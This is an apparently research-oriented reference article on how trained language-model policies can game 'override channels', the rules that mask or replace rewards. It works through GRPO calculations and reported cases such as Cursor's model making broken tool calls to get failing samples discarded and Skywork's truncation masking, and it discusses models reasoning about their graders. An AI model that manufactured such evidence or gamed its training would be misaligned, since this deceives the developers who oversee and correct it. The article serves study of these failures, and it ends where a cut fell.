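# Override channels as a target for reward hacking: how a trained policy can manufacture the evidence that suspends its objective

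## What an override channel is and how a policy can misuse it

An override channel is a rule in an AI model's training that suspends or replaces the training objective for some outputs when a condition holds. For example, the training program might ignore the scores from two automated judges when they differ widely on the same answer. Designers add such rules because an objective can be wrong for some outputs, and it seems better to stop applying it where it is visibly failing than to keep training the model to satisfy it. But the condition depends partly on what the model writes. If outputs that trigger the rule fare better than they would have under the objective, training makes them more common, and the model learns to produce signs of a failing objective when the objective is working. This is a form of reward hacking in the broad sense, because the model gets favourable treatment from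 training without doing the intended job.

### Policies, rewards and updates

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to each possible output. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a rule a policy. In training, the policy samples an answer, a scoring rule gives it a number called the reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring answers more probable. The specified objective is the scoring rule that the designers wrote down and train on by default. It may be a suite of software tests, a checker that compares a final answer with the known one, a reward model (a second network that predicts which answers people prefer), or a language model acting as judge.

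The usual update is a policy gradient. For every sampled answer the algorithm finds the change in parameters that would make that answer more likely, then multiplies this change by the answer's advantage, meaning how much better the answer scored than the average of comparable answers. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, draws the comparison group from a single prompt. The policy writes $K$ answers to that prompt, and in the simplest version answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, has the advantage

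$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k$$

Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the size of the advantage but not its sign.

The sign matters most. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work out roughly what one small step of size $\eta$ does to the probability $\pi(y_i)$ of answer $y_i$, taken on its own:

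$$\Delta \log \pi(y_i) \approx \eta \, A_i \, \lVert \nabla \log \pi(y_i) \rVert^2$$

The step size is positive and the squared term cannot be negative, so a positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that an answer with zero advantage contributes no update. Such an answer can still become more likely when an update pushes failing answers down, because probabilities must sum to one.

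The update reinforces any kind of output that happens to come with a positive advantage. Its arithmetic includes no term for purpose, so this happens whether or not anything in the model represents the reason for the advantage.

### Why designers would want to set an objective aside

A specified objective is nearly always a proxy for something harder to measure. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write $r^*$ for what the developers want and $\tilde r$ for the reward that training uses, and call the difference $r^* - \tilde r$ the proxy gap. The gap arises because one number has to stand for many things. A flawed grader can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score, and if the fabrication is easier to produce, optimization drifts toward it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure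 when it becomes a target.

In software tasks, the reward usually comes from running hidden tests on the model's patch. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists known ways to earn it without solving the task, including editing or deleting the tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, and exiting early with a success status. Training can also penalise correct work when the checker wrongly rejects it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of a mathematics dataset in which more than 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker had marked wrong were right.

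Collecting more data from the same objective is not guaranteed to expose these errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) considers a verifier, an automatic check that accepts or rejects each answer, which accepts every correct answer and possibly some wrong ones. The paper proves that the full training record of prompts, answers, verdicts and gradients has the same distribution whether or not any accepted answer is wrong. A monitor that reads only this record therefore raises the alarm equally often in both cases. The theorem does not rule out detection by a monitor that also uses outside information, such as prior knowledge of programming. The paper's remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers for true correctness.

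So a designer who worries about the proxy gap has to look for evidence outside the objective, and needs a rule for acting on it. One natural rule, with wording borrowed from American courts, is to set the objective aside when there is "clear and convincing" evidence that it departs from what the designers meant, and to train instead on the inferred intent, an estimate of what they wanted. Several existing methods do part of this. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, treats disagreement among value estimates and among (simulated) human annotators as evidence that the reward is untrustworthy, shrinks the reward accordingly, and reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents in gridworlds and simulated control tasks. The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses human preferences to correct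 a hand-written reward only where that reward is wrongly high.

### Evidence, threshold, switch, fallback

Every override channel has four parts. The override evidence is a measured quantity, such as the distance between two judges' scores. The threshold is the level of evidence above which the override takes effect. The switch is the step that stops the specified objective from applying to an output. The fallback is what applies instead.

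The training method RaRE has all four. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) introduces it for medical and scientific questions that have no automatic check. Two language models grade each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The evidence is the gap between their ratings divided by the largest possible gap. With a threshold of 0.30 on a five-point scale, the switch operates when the ratings differ by more than 1.2 points. The algorithm then replaces the answer's reward with the average reward of the other, undisputed answers to that prompt, which makes its advantage exactly zero. This fallback is masking, because the sample drops out of the update and is neither rewarded nor punished. Masking seems to help: with one pair of judges, it removed only about 5% of the answers, and the trained model scored 0.347 on a medical benchmark, compared with 0.307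 when training averaged the two judges' ratings.

Override evidence can come from disagreement between judges, or from a human or machine reviewer who cannot tell what an answer does or whether it is right. It can also come from a detector for a specific problem, such as cheating or a fault in the test environment.

Besides masking, the fallback can be a substitute reward or holding the output for human review. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), the technical report on an open coding agent, describes a design that combines several of these. Audits of the agent's recorded work exclude confirmed cheating from training and can flag suspicious cases for further review. When a run fails, the design first assigns the failure to a cause. The policy learns from its own errors, while the training program masks environment faults that are "unrelated to policy behavior". However, an agent that can crash its own sandbox,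 or leave it in a state that looks like an infrastructure fault, has some influence over whether its failure is masked. *IQuest-Q1* does not report that this happened.

### Producing the evidence

Training raises the probability of outputs that push the override evidence over the threshold, because those outputs fare better under the fallback than they would have under the specified objective. The resulting evidence is manufactured, in that it exists because training favoured outputs that produce it and not because the objective is wrong.

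In an invented example, a coding model earns 1 when its program passes the tests and 0 when it fails. Because the tests sometimes reject good programs, the designers add a rule that if an automated reader finds the code too tangled to follow, the test result does not count and the program goes to a human reviewer. Reviewers give such programs 0.6 on average, since code they cannot follow might be right. On a hard task, the model produces a group of eight answers. One passes, six fail, and one is a tangled program that would also have failed but goes to review and gets 0.6. The average reward is 0.2, so the passing program has an advantage of 0.8 and each plain failure has −0.2. The tangled program has an advantage of 0.4, so the update makes tangled code more likely.

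If the fallback had masked the tangled program instead of scoring it 0.6, that program would have had an advantage of zero, while the plain failures had about −0.14. Masking encourages tangling less than the 0.6 does, but the tangled program still avoids the negative advantage that the plain failures receive. On an easy task where the other seven programs all pass, a score of 0.6 is below the average, so the update discourages tangling. Whether the policy benefits from triggering the override therefore depends on how the fallback compares with what the output could otherwise expect to receive.

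The tests in this example may be good. In ordinary reward hacking the policy scores high on a flawed objective, whereas here it escapes the objective, so even a flawless one gives no protection. The same behavior can fall into either category, depending on how the training setup handles it. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, describes a training run in which the agent learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its tool calls (the commands by which a model operates other software). The strings overwhelmed the language model that served as judge, and it passed answers that should have failed. That was ordinary reward hacking, because confusing the judge led directly to a passing grade. If the designers had instead sent every confusing answer to a separate review, the same strings would have triggered an override.

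A policy that learns to hide from a detector produces outputs that don't trigger it, so the designers see too little evidence, whereas pressure on an override channel leads them to see too much. Which behavior develops depends on what follows the trigger. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment in which an expert could stop the policy, and each stop ended the episode. The policy learned to avoid being stopped even though the researchers had set the reward for interventions to zero. Losing the rest of the episode was enough of a penalty, and the policy's success rate collapsed in the process. A trigger that leads to milder treatment than the objective offers would instead encourage the policy to set it off.

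The two failures also mislead in different ways. If a policy has learned to evade a detector, the detector shows no problem. A policy that has learned to seek a trigger instead raises the alarm rate. The team may then reasonably conclude that the policy's objective is bad and widen the override, which gives the policy more of what it learned to seek.

All this assumes that a policy can change the evidence, and it can change at least one kind, disagreement among reward models. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, trained one language model to write answers on which a set of preference models would disagree, and a second to write answers that resist this. On new prompts, the trained pair produced more comparisons above a preset level of disagreement than the untrained pair did. The researchers wanted to find errors in the preference models and send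 them to people for labelling. They rewarded disagreement directly, so the experiment shows that ordinary training can teach a policy to produce this kind of evidence, but not whether a policy would learn to produce it in order to trigger a fallback.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes an older, theoretical version of this worry. It calls a reward-learning process "riggable" when the agent's choice of policy can shift, on average, which reward it ends up with.

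### What kind of evidence exists

A complete intent override would gather evidence that the specified objective departs from what the designers meant and, once that evidence passed a threshold, train the affected outputs on an estimate of the intent. As of early December 2026, no published experiment seems to train a policy under such a rule and measure whether the policy learns to trigger it. RaRE is the closest in structure, but its fallback is a mask rather than an estimate of intent, and Liu and colleagues aimed to measure the quality of the trained model, not whether the policy had learned to make its judges disagree.

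Most of what is known comes from simpler mechanisms with the same structure: discarded samples, rewards for abstaining, filters on judge disagreement, appeals against a checker's verdict, and detectors for cheating. The clearest real case involves discarded samples at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. Cursor used to discard training examples with invalid tool calls, and its model began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

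How far such cases carry over to override channels is a matter of judgment. They are good evidence that gradient training finds a rewarded way out of a task when the policy's ordinary behaviour already comes close to it. A broken tool call is especially easy to find because the model makes some by accident, the check is yes or no, and nobody has to be persuaded. Convincing a careful reviewer that an objective misrepresents its designers' wishes is much harder. A policy might rarely produce an output that does this, which would leave little for training to reinforce. However, current models are good at persuasion and at writing plausible technical arguments, so the initial success rate may not be low.

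## When triggering an override pays, and how training finds the trigger

In the invented coding example, the tangled program gained because the reviewer's 0.6 beat the 0 that the tests would have given it. To work out when this happens in general, it helps to write down the reward that the policy actually trains on. Let $r(y)$ be the score of output $y$ under the specified objective, $e(y)$ the override evidence, $\tau$ the threshold, and $f(y)$ the value of the fallback. The effective reward is

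$$R_{\text{eff}}(y)=\begin{cases} r(y) & \text{if } e(y)\le\tau\\ f(y) & \text{if } e(y)>\tau\end{cases}$$

Training optimises the whole expression and can raise the average reward through either line, although designers tend to think of the top line as the objective and the bottom line as an exception.

### The payoff condition

Suppose the policy could answer a prompt in one of two ways. An ordinary attempt at the task has an expected score of $H$, the best available from complying. A contrived output, one that makes the objective look broken, triggers the override with probability $p$ and then receives the fallback value $F$. If it fails to trigger the override, the specified objective still applies and gives it $L$, which is usually less than $H$ because contriving the evidence spoils the work. The contrived output is worth $pF+(1-p)L$ on average. If $F$ is greater than $L$, this exceeds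 $H$ when

$$p>\frac{H-L}{F-L}$$

If $L=0.3$, $F=0.9$ and ordinary attempts score $H=0.6$, the chance of successfully triggering the override must exceed 0.3/0.6, or 50%. If $H=0.36$, it must exceed only 0.06/0.6, or 10%. If $H=0.9$, even certain success would bring no gain.

So the incentive to trigger an override is strongest where the policy does badly. This makes the override log harder to interpret, because hard prompts are also where judges plausibly disagree most and where reviewers get lost. We would expect overrides to cluster on hard prompts whether the evidence was manufactured or genuine.

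If contriving sacrifices nothing, so that $L=H$, any chance of success makes it worthwhile. If success is certain, the condition reduces to $F>H$, which has the same form as Chow's threshold, the classical rule for when a classifier should decline to answer.

Cursor's broken tool calls come close to the second of these. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a solved task earned 1, a failed one −1 and a discarded example 0. A broken call always led to a discard, so making one gave a higher expected reward than attempting the task whenever $H$ was below 0, meaning the model had a less than even chance of solving it. This is consistent with Jackson and colleagues' observation that the broken calls appeared on tasks the model was likely to fail.

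The formula assumes that ordinary attempts never trigger the override. If they do so with probability $p_0$, they collect the fallback some of the time as well, and the condition becomes

$$p>\frac{(H-L)+p_0(F-H)}{F-L}$$

With $H=0.6$ and $p_0=0.2$, the required chance rises from 50% to 60%. A channel that often fires by accident therefore gives a contrived output less of an advantage, but it also sets the objective aside more often than the designers wanted.

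Gradient training favours contrived outputs at lower success rates than a careful planner would accept, because the update compares them with what the policy currently writes for that prompt, not with the best it could write. If ordinary attempts now average $h$, contrived outputs become more likely when their success rate $p>(h-L)/(F-L)$. For a policy that averages 0.36 today but could reach 0.6 with practice, training encourages contriving at any success rate above 10%, while a planner that anticipated the improvement would require 50%. The required rate rises as the ordinary average improves, so the trigger is easiest to learn early in training or on tasks the policy still does badly.

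### Fallbacks that attract and fallbacks that repel

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) contains the same inequality, for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent maximises one utility function if nobody presses the button and another, which gives a fixed payoff for shutting down, if somebody does. The paper proves that the agent will sacrifice some utility to make a press less likely if the shutdown payoff is too low, and to make a press more likely if it is too high. The condition for the second result is exactly the payoff condition above, with the shutdown payoff as $F$, when an ordinary action never leads to a press. The paper also notes that an agent that cannot reach its own button might do harm on purpose so that its programmers press it.

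A policy gains by triggering a fallback that is worth more than complying, and by avoiding one that is worth less. No fixed value for the fallback is neutral, not even zero. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) point out that if shutdown gives a return of 0, an agent gains by preventing shutdown when it expects a positive return and by causing it when it expects a negative one.

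Researchers in imitation learning, where an agent learns from recordings of an expert, encountered this as a bug. Their algorithms gave no reward after an episode ended, so ending was worth zero by default. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) describes agents that kept collecting small positive rewards without attempting the task. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes agents that ended the episode as soon as they could because every step had a negative reward. In both cases, the code set the value of stopping unintentionally, and leaving an output unscored can do the same for the value of triggering an override.

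Making the fallback bad enough that no policy would seek it would also suppress real evidence of faults in the objective. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, study a similar tradeoff in agents that cannot always see their rewards. Their algorithm treats an unseen reward as unknown, not as zero, and after enough exploration assumes the worst about any reward it has never observed. In their illustration, one action leads to gold bars, another to a snake, and a third to something the agent can never see, which may be a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. The agent takes the gold and gives up the possible treasure. Similarly, a policy trained with a harsh fallback produces fewer outputs that would expose a real fault, along with fewer contrived ones, so the channel stops collecting the evidence it exists to collect.

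Under GRPO, whether a score attracts or repels the policy depends on the group's average score, which is why the same score of 0.6 reinforced tangled code on a hard task and discouraged it on an easy one. Masking treats the output as though it had earned exactly that average, which is better than failing and worse than succeeding.

Soares and colleagues suggest giving the two branches equal value, an idea that later became the compensation payment. Ordinary training does not produce this balance by itself. Leike and colleagues note that some algorithms, such as Q-learning, can be indifferent to interruptions that override the agent's actions, but that policy gradient methods are not unless modified. GRPO is a policy gradient method.

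### A calculation with three outcomes

Training can act on the payoff condition even if the policy never works it out. The calculation below is original to this reference and uses roughly the smallest case in which the effect appears.

A policy responds to one prompt with a right answer (probability 0.1), a wrong answer (0.5), or an output that triggers the override (0.4). A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The policy stores one adjustable number per outcome, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities by making each outcome's probability proportional to $e^{\text{logit}}$. The advantage is the standard GRPO one, including the division by the standard deviation, as He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, write it out. In a large group, the mean and standard deviation are close to those of the policy itself. An expected step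 of size 1 then changes the logit of outcome $k$ by

$$\Delta z_k=\pi_k\,(A_k-\bar A),\qquad \bar A=\sum_j \pi_j A_j$$

and the new probability is $\pi_k e^{\Delta z_k}$ divided by the sum of the same quantity over all three outcomes. (With right-or-wrong rewards, the expected GRPO update is a rescaled policy gradient, as *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives for groups with at least one success and one failure.)

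Suppose first that there is no override and the trigger scores 0 like any wrong answer. The mean reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.1\times0.9}=0.3$. The right answer has an advantage of $0.9/0.3=3$, and the other two outcomes each have $-0.1/0.3\approx-0.33$. The average advantage is zero, so the logits change by $+0.300$, $-0.167$ and $-0.133$. The weights become 0.135, 0.423 and 0.350, which add up to 0.908, and the trigger's share falls from 0.400 to $0.350/0.908\approx0.385$.

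Suppose training now masks the trigger but still counts it as a zero in the group's mean and standard deviation. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) does this to a research agent's runs that hit a length or turn limit before producing an answer. The right and wrong answers keep their advantages and the trigger's becomes 0, which raises $\bar A$ to 0.133. The logits of the right answer, wrong answer and trigger change by $+0.287$, $-0.233$ and $-0.053$. Their weights become 0.133, 0.396 and 0.379, so the trigger's share rises to about 0.417.

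In the final case, training masks the trigger and also leaves it out of the mean and standard deviation. One in six of the remaining answers is right, so the mean is 0.167 and the standard deviation is 0.373. The advantage is 2.24 for the right answer and −0.45 for the wrong answer. The logits of the right answer, the wrong answer and the trigger change by $+0.224$, $-0.224$ and 0, so their weights become 0.125, 0.400 and 0.400. The trigger's share rises to $0.400/0.925\approx0.432$.

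The table adds a fourth treatment for comparison, in which the trigger goes to a reviewer who gives it 0.6.

| Treatment of the trigger | Advantage: right | Advantage: wrong | Advantage: trigger | Trigger's share after one step | Right answer's share after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as wrong | 3.00 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0.385 | 0.149 |
| Masked, counted in the average | 3.00 | −0.33 | 0 | 0.417 | 0.147 |
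| Masked, left out of the average | 2.24 | −0.45 | 0 | 0.432 | 0.135 |
| Given a fallback score of 0.6 | 1.84 | −0.95 | 0.73 | 0.553 | 0.124 |

With more lenient treatment, triggering increases faster and the policy learns the task more slowly. Real training gives some support for the order of the first three rows, since He and colleagues saw truncated answers become steadily more common only when they masked those answers and left them out of the average.

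In the left-out case, the trigger gains probability although its logit doesn't move. The wrong answer loses 0.100 of weight and the right answer gains only 0.025, so the total shrinks and the trigger's unchanged 0.400 becomes a larger share of it. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) derives the mechanism for single tokens, the word fragments a language model writes one at a time. Penalising a token raises the logits of all the others in proportion to their current probability, and rewarding it lowers them in the same way. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves a corollary, that the most probable alternative receives the largest increase.

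The effect is large in practice. Zhu and colleagues trained a model by penalizing only its wrong answers, and its first-attempt accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose from 63.2% to 75.7%. The probability removed from wrong answers went to good ones because those were already likely under the model. If a masked trigger is among the likely alternatives, some of the probability goes to it.

The left-out case follows a simple rule. Write $R$, $W$ and $T$ for right, wrong and trigger. Working through the standard deviation shows that the logits of $R$ and $W$ move by equal and opposite amounts, $+\sqrt{\pi_R\pi_W}$ and $-\sqrt{\pi_R\pi_W}$. In a softmax, the log-probability of an outcome changes, to first order, by its own logit change minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit changes. The trigger's own change is zero, which leaves

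$$\Delta\log\pi_T\approx\sqrt{\pi_R\pi_W}\,(\pi_W-\pi_R)$$

So to first order, the trigger's probability grows exactly when wrong answers are more likely than right ones. On an easier prompt, where the probabilities are 0.4 for right, 0.2 for wrong and again 0.4 for the trigger, the right answer's logit rises by 0.283 and the wrong answer's falls by the same amount. The unnormalized weights become 0.531, 0.151 and 0.400, so the trigger's share falls to about 0.37.

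The rule also implies that the trigger's growth can stop by itself. If the same step is repeated on the hard prompt, the trigger's share reaches about 47% after three steps, when right answers are nearly as common as wrong ones. By the seventh step, it is below its starting value. In real training the growth may not stop, because new hard prompts keep arriving and a habit learned on one prompt can carry over to others.

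On prompts that the policy never solves, if training leaves out the masked outputs, all the remaining answers are wrong and get equal rewards, so the advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change. A fallback score still reinforces the trigger. If the policy answers wrongly with probability 0.6 and triggers the override with probability 0.4, a fallback score of 0.6 raises the trigger's probability to 0.64 in one step. A fallback score of 0.01 would have the same effect, because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards cancels the size of the gap between them.

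These shares are not forecasts for a real model, because the calculation gives each outcome a single logit, whereas "wrong" in practice covers thousands of different outputs. If each output had its own logit, the rule would compare the probability of one typical wrong output with that of one typical right output, and wrong answers are often more varied. A neural network falls between these two cases because similar outputs share parameters.

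### Drift and deliberate triggering

Training raises the trigger's share on hard prompts, where the policy usually fails, and lowers it on easy prompts, where the policy usually succeeds. A model that can tell the two kinds of prompt apart will therefore come to trigger the override selectively, on the tasks it would have got wrong. This looks like strategy, but no step of the calculation involves a plan. We call this process drift. Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor's model "figured out" that it could "deliberately" make a broken call on such tasks. Drift would produce the same behaviour, so their wording does not settle whether the model understood the rule.

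Drift requires that the policy sometimes produces the trigger by accident, and that training treats those accidents better than the failures around them. If a policy starts with probabilities of 0.05 for the right answer, 0.90 for the wrong answer and 0.05 for the trigger, one step raises the trigger's probability to 0.060 when training masks the trigger and leaves it out of the average, and to 0.059 when training scores it as wrong. Nearly all of that early rise comes from probability leaving the dominant wrong answer, and almost none from the override. A rising trigger rate in the first steps of a run is therefore weak evidence that the policy is manufacturing evidence. A better test is to compare the run with a second one that scores the trigger as a failure.

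Deliberate triggering requires much more of the model. It has to know that an override exists, what sets it off and what follows, have some idea of its own chance of failing, and act on those beliefs. Theoretical work often assumes most of this. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues analyse knows how its reward function will be chosen and picks its policy accordingly. In their example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. A banker's rewards are easier to earn than a doctor's, and the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so the child asks the mother.

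Whether language models meet these requirements is partly an empirical question, and the evidence has changed. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked how often o3, one of the company's reasoning models, reasoned about how its task was graded or monitored. Over a stretch of training before any safety training, such reasoning became more common on both capability tests and alignment tests. In one environment it rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase. However, successful reward hacking in the training environments remained very rare over the same stretch, so a model can think about its grader often without exploiting it.

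In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether such beliefs cause behaviour. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task, and the other's implied that it rewards honesty. Both copies then got a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A late checkpoint from o3's capability training broke the promise 87% of the time under the first belief and 9% under the second. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. These results show that a model can change its behaviour based on what it believes about grading, and that this effect grew over the training run. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures do not describe a released product.

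The same method could separate drift from deliberate triggering. Researchers would train one copy of a policy to believe that a triggered override leads to lenient review, and another to believe that it leads to a penalty. If the habit comes from drift alone, both copies should trigger the override at about the same rate. If the policy acts on the rule, the rates should differ. No one seems to have published an experiment that does this on an override channel. Reading the model's written reasoning is a poorer substitute, because a model can act on a plan it doesn't state. On tests built to detect reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that the o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so the absence of a stated plan does not establish drift.

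The distinction affects how well a repair would work. Drift should reverse gradually once training scores the trigger as a failure, as Cursor did with broken calls. A model that acts on its beliefs about the rule might stop as soon as it learned of the change, but it might also try an override it had never seen in training. Deliberate triggering can also start drift when accidental triggers are too rare to do so. A model that understands the rule would produce the first successes on purpose, and ordinary updates would then make them more common.

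## Discarded training samples: policies that learn to be excluded

Leaving a sample out of training is the simplest fallback. Developers often add it as data cleaning, so they don't think of it as part of the reward. The most direct evidence that policies learn to trigger fallbacks involves these discarded samples, and it comes from Cursor's product and from research groups that masked answers that exceeded a length limit.

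### Broken calls and clarifying questions at Cursor

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, partly on real use. The company gives users a version of the model, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the parameters, tests the result and releases it, all in about five hours. Jackson and colleagues (2026) report that during this training Composer learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the pipeline discarded any example that contained one.

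The discard rule determined which data to keep, so a review of the reward function alone could easily have missed it. Jackson and colleagues draw a similar lesson, that the model can find something to exploit at every point in the production system, from collecting the data to computing the reward.

Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. This has little downside, because a broken call is never what the user wanted. *PGPO* (2026), which trains agents over many turns, also penalizes invalid actions, and they became rarer during the run. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, 0.33% of the agent's actions were invalid over the whole run but only 0.04% in the last 30 steps. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the figures were 1.69% and 0.13%. This trend is the opposite of what Cursor saw, though the penalty may not be the cause, since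 an improving agent might take fewer invalid actions anyway.

In the second case at Cursor, part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made to users' code, and a bad edit could lower the reward. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it hadn't written. A question therefore worked like an override that suspended the edit-based part of the objective. Jackson and colleagues write that the editing rate falls "precipitously" without intervention. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the behaviour.

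Cursor could not simply score every question as a failure here, because a question is the right response to an ambiguous request, and the company also wanted Composer to be less eager to edit. A reward could in principle balance asking and editing without a special rule. If a question earned nothing and a good edit earned something, the policy would ask only when it expected an edit to do harm, and the editing rate would settle at some level. Jackson and colleagues write that a quirk in their reward function kept the incentive from ever reversing, but they don't describe the quirk or the repair in enough detail for others to check their own rewards for the same fault.

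They also don't report how often the broken calls occurred before or after the fix, or compare the results with a run that penalized such calls from the start. The case is therefore good evidence that the behaviour can appear in a commercial system, but weak evidence about how large or fast the effect is.

### Why training programs mask unfinished answers

Masking of overlong answers is better documented, because several groups have trained models with and without it. A reasoning model writes out its working before it gives a final answer. To save computing time, the training program cuts off any answer that reaches a maximum length in tokens. The checker finds no final answer in the truncated text and marks it wrong, even if the working was sound and a few hundred more tokens would have finished it.

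*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system built by ByteDance and academic partners, argues that this penalty is misleading. A model that loses reward for a sound but long argument may learn that the argument was bad. The paper's remedy, overlong filtering, masks every truncated answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the rule as a formula. If $\ell_{i,t}$ is the usual training term for token $t$ of answer $i$, and $|o_i|$ is the answer's length, the loss becomes

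$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{\sum_i m_i\sum_t \ell_{i,t}}{\sum_i m_i\,|o_i|}$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if the answer ended by itself and 0 if the limit cut it off. In the terms used so far, the override evidence is the answer's length, the threshold is the limit, and the fallback is masking.

The designers are right to worry in this case, because the checker's verdict on a truncated answer is unreliable. The filter also seemed to work. On AIME 2024, a competition mathematics exam used as a benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 30 when trained with plain GRPO and 36 when the filter was added.

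However, *DAPO*, the best-known source for masking long answers, also introduces a length penalty. In its main setup, the penalty rises linearly from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at 20,480, and stays at 1 for longer answers. The paper's results table lists the masking filter and the penalty as successive additions on the way to a final score of 50. But according to the *Recipe* for DAPO in the documentation for verl, the software library on which the team built the system, most of the paper's experiments, including the best one, ran without the filter because it overlapped with the penalty, so the best result seems to have come from penalizing long answers rather than masking them.

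### Skywork's three-way comparison

He et al., at Skywork AI, isolated the effect of the mask by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open reasoning model, under three rules that differed only in how they treated truncated answers. In all three cases, they sampled 16 answers to each problem, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer.

Under the first rule there is no mask. A truncated answer has a reward of 0 and gets an advantage like any other:

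$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_{\text{all}})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{\text{all}})}$$

The other two rules are the two forms of masking from the three-outcome calculation in the previous section. The second keeps this formula for finished answers, and the third leaves truncated answers out of the mean and standard deviation, so that a finished answer gets

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_{\text{finished}})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{\text{finished}})}$$

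| Treatment of truncated answers | Truncated share | Accuracy, all answers | Accuracy, finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | Fell | Rose | Dropped sharply early on |
| Masked, counted in the average | Fell less | Rose | Dropped sharply early on |
| Masked, left out of the average | Rose steadily | Fell | Rose |

He and colleagues write that the last result looks like "a form of reward hacking". The policy was getting better at the answers that training scored, while sending more and more answers past the limit, where they were not scored.

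Suppose a policy finishes 60 of 100 answers and gets 30 right, so its accuracy is 50% on finished answers and 30% overall. If 20 of the wrong answers now run past the limit, accuracy on finished answers rises to 75%, but overall accuracy stays at 30% because those answers were already wrong. Overall accuracy falls only if the policy also produces fewer right answers within the limit. The fall in overall accuracy therefore means that Skywork's model lost some right answers, in addition to letting wrong ones run past the limit.

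He et al. explain the pressure on length by writing overall accuracy as $pq$, where $p$ is the probability that the policy finishes an answer to a given problem and $q$ is the accuracy of the answers it finishes. Training can therefore raise the average reward by making the policy finish more often or answer more accurately.

The same split shows what each mask does to the update. For a large group, and before the division by the standard deviation, each finished answer contributes its reward minus some baseline $b$. Averaging over finished answers gives an expected update of

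$$p\,\nabla q+(q-b)\,\nabla p$$

The first term pushes the policy to be right more often when it finishes, and the second pushes it to finish. Leaving truncated answers out of the average makes $b=q$, and the second term vanishes. Counting them as zeros instead makes $b=pq$, and the second term is $(1-p)\,q\,\nabla p$. Without a mask, the truncated answers add another $pq\,\nabla p$ through their negative advantages, which brings the second term to $q\,\nabla p$.

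So if a policy finishes 60% of its answers, the pressure to finish is at full strength without a mask, at 40% when masked answers still count in the average, and at zero when they don't. This matches the order of the three runs. Under the milder mask, the pressure also falls as the policy finishes more answers, and only 5% of it remains at a finishing rate of 95%.

Without that pressure, the truncated share could rise or fall as a side effect of learning to answer better. In the three-outcome calculation, it rose when wrong answers outnumbered right ones. We would expect Skywork's result if enough of the training problems were hard for the model at that length.

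He and colleagues then tested the trained models with a 32K-token limit, which is long enough for most answers to finish. All three scored the same on AIME 2024, so the masks brought no benefit at that limit, and the model trained without a mask used fewer tokens. Skywork left the mask out of its final recipe.

The same report describes unmasked training of a model outside the three-way comparison, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, also with an 8K limit. At the start, about 40% of its answers hit the limit. Over the first 100 steps, its overall accuracy rose mainly because the truncated share fell sharply, while accuracy on finished answers dropped. *DAPO* warned about this problem. The model first learned to write shorter answers, and only later learned to answer correctly within the limit.

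*PAEC* (2026) reports a similar adaptation with a tighter limit of 3,072 tokens. Truncated answers could not earn a positive reward, and the share of answers that were truncated fell quickly from about a tenth and stayed low.

### Where the mask helped

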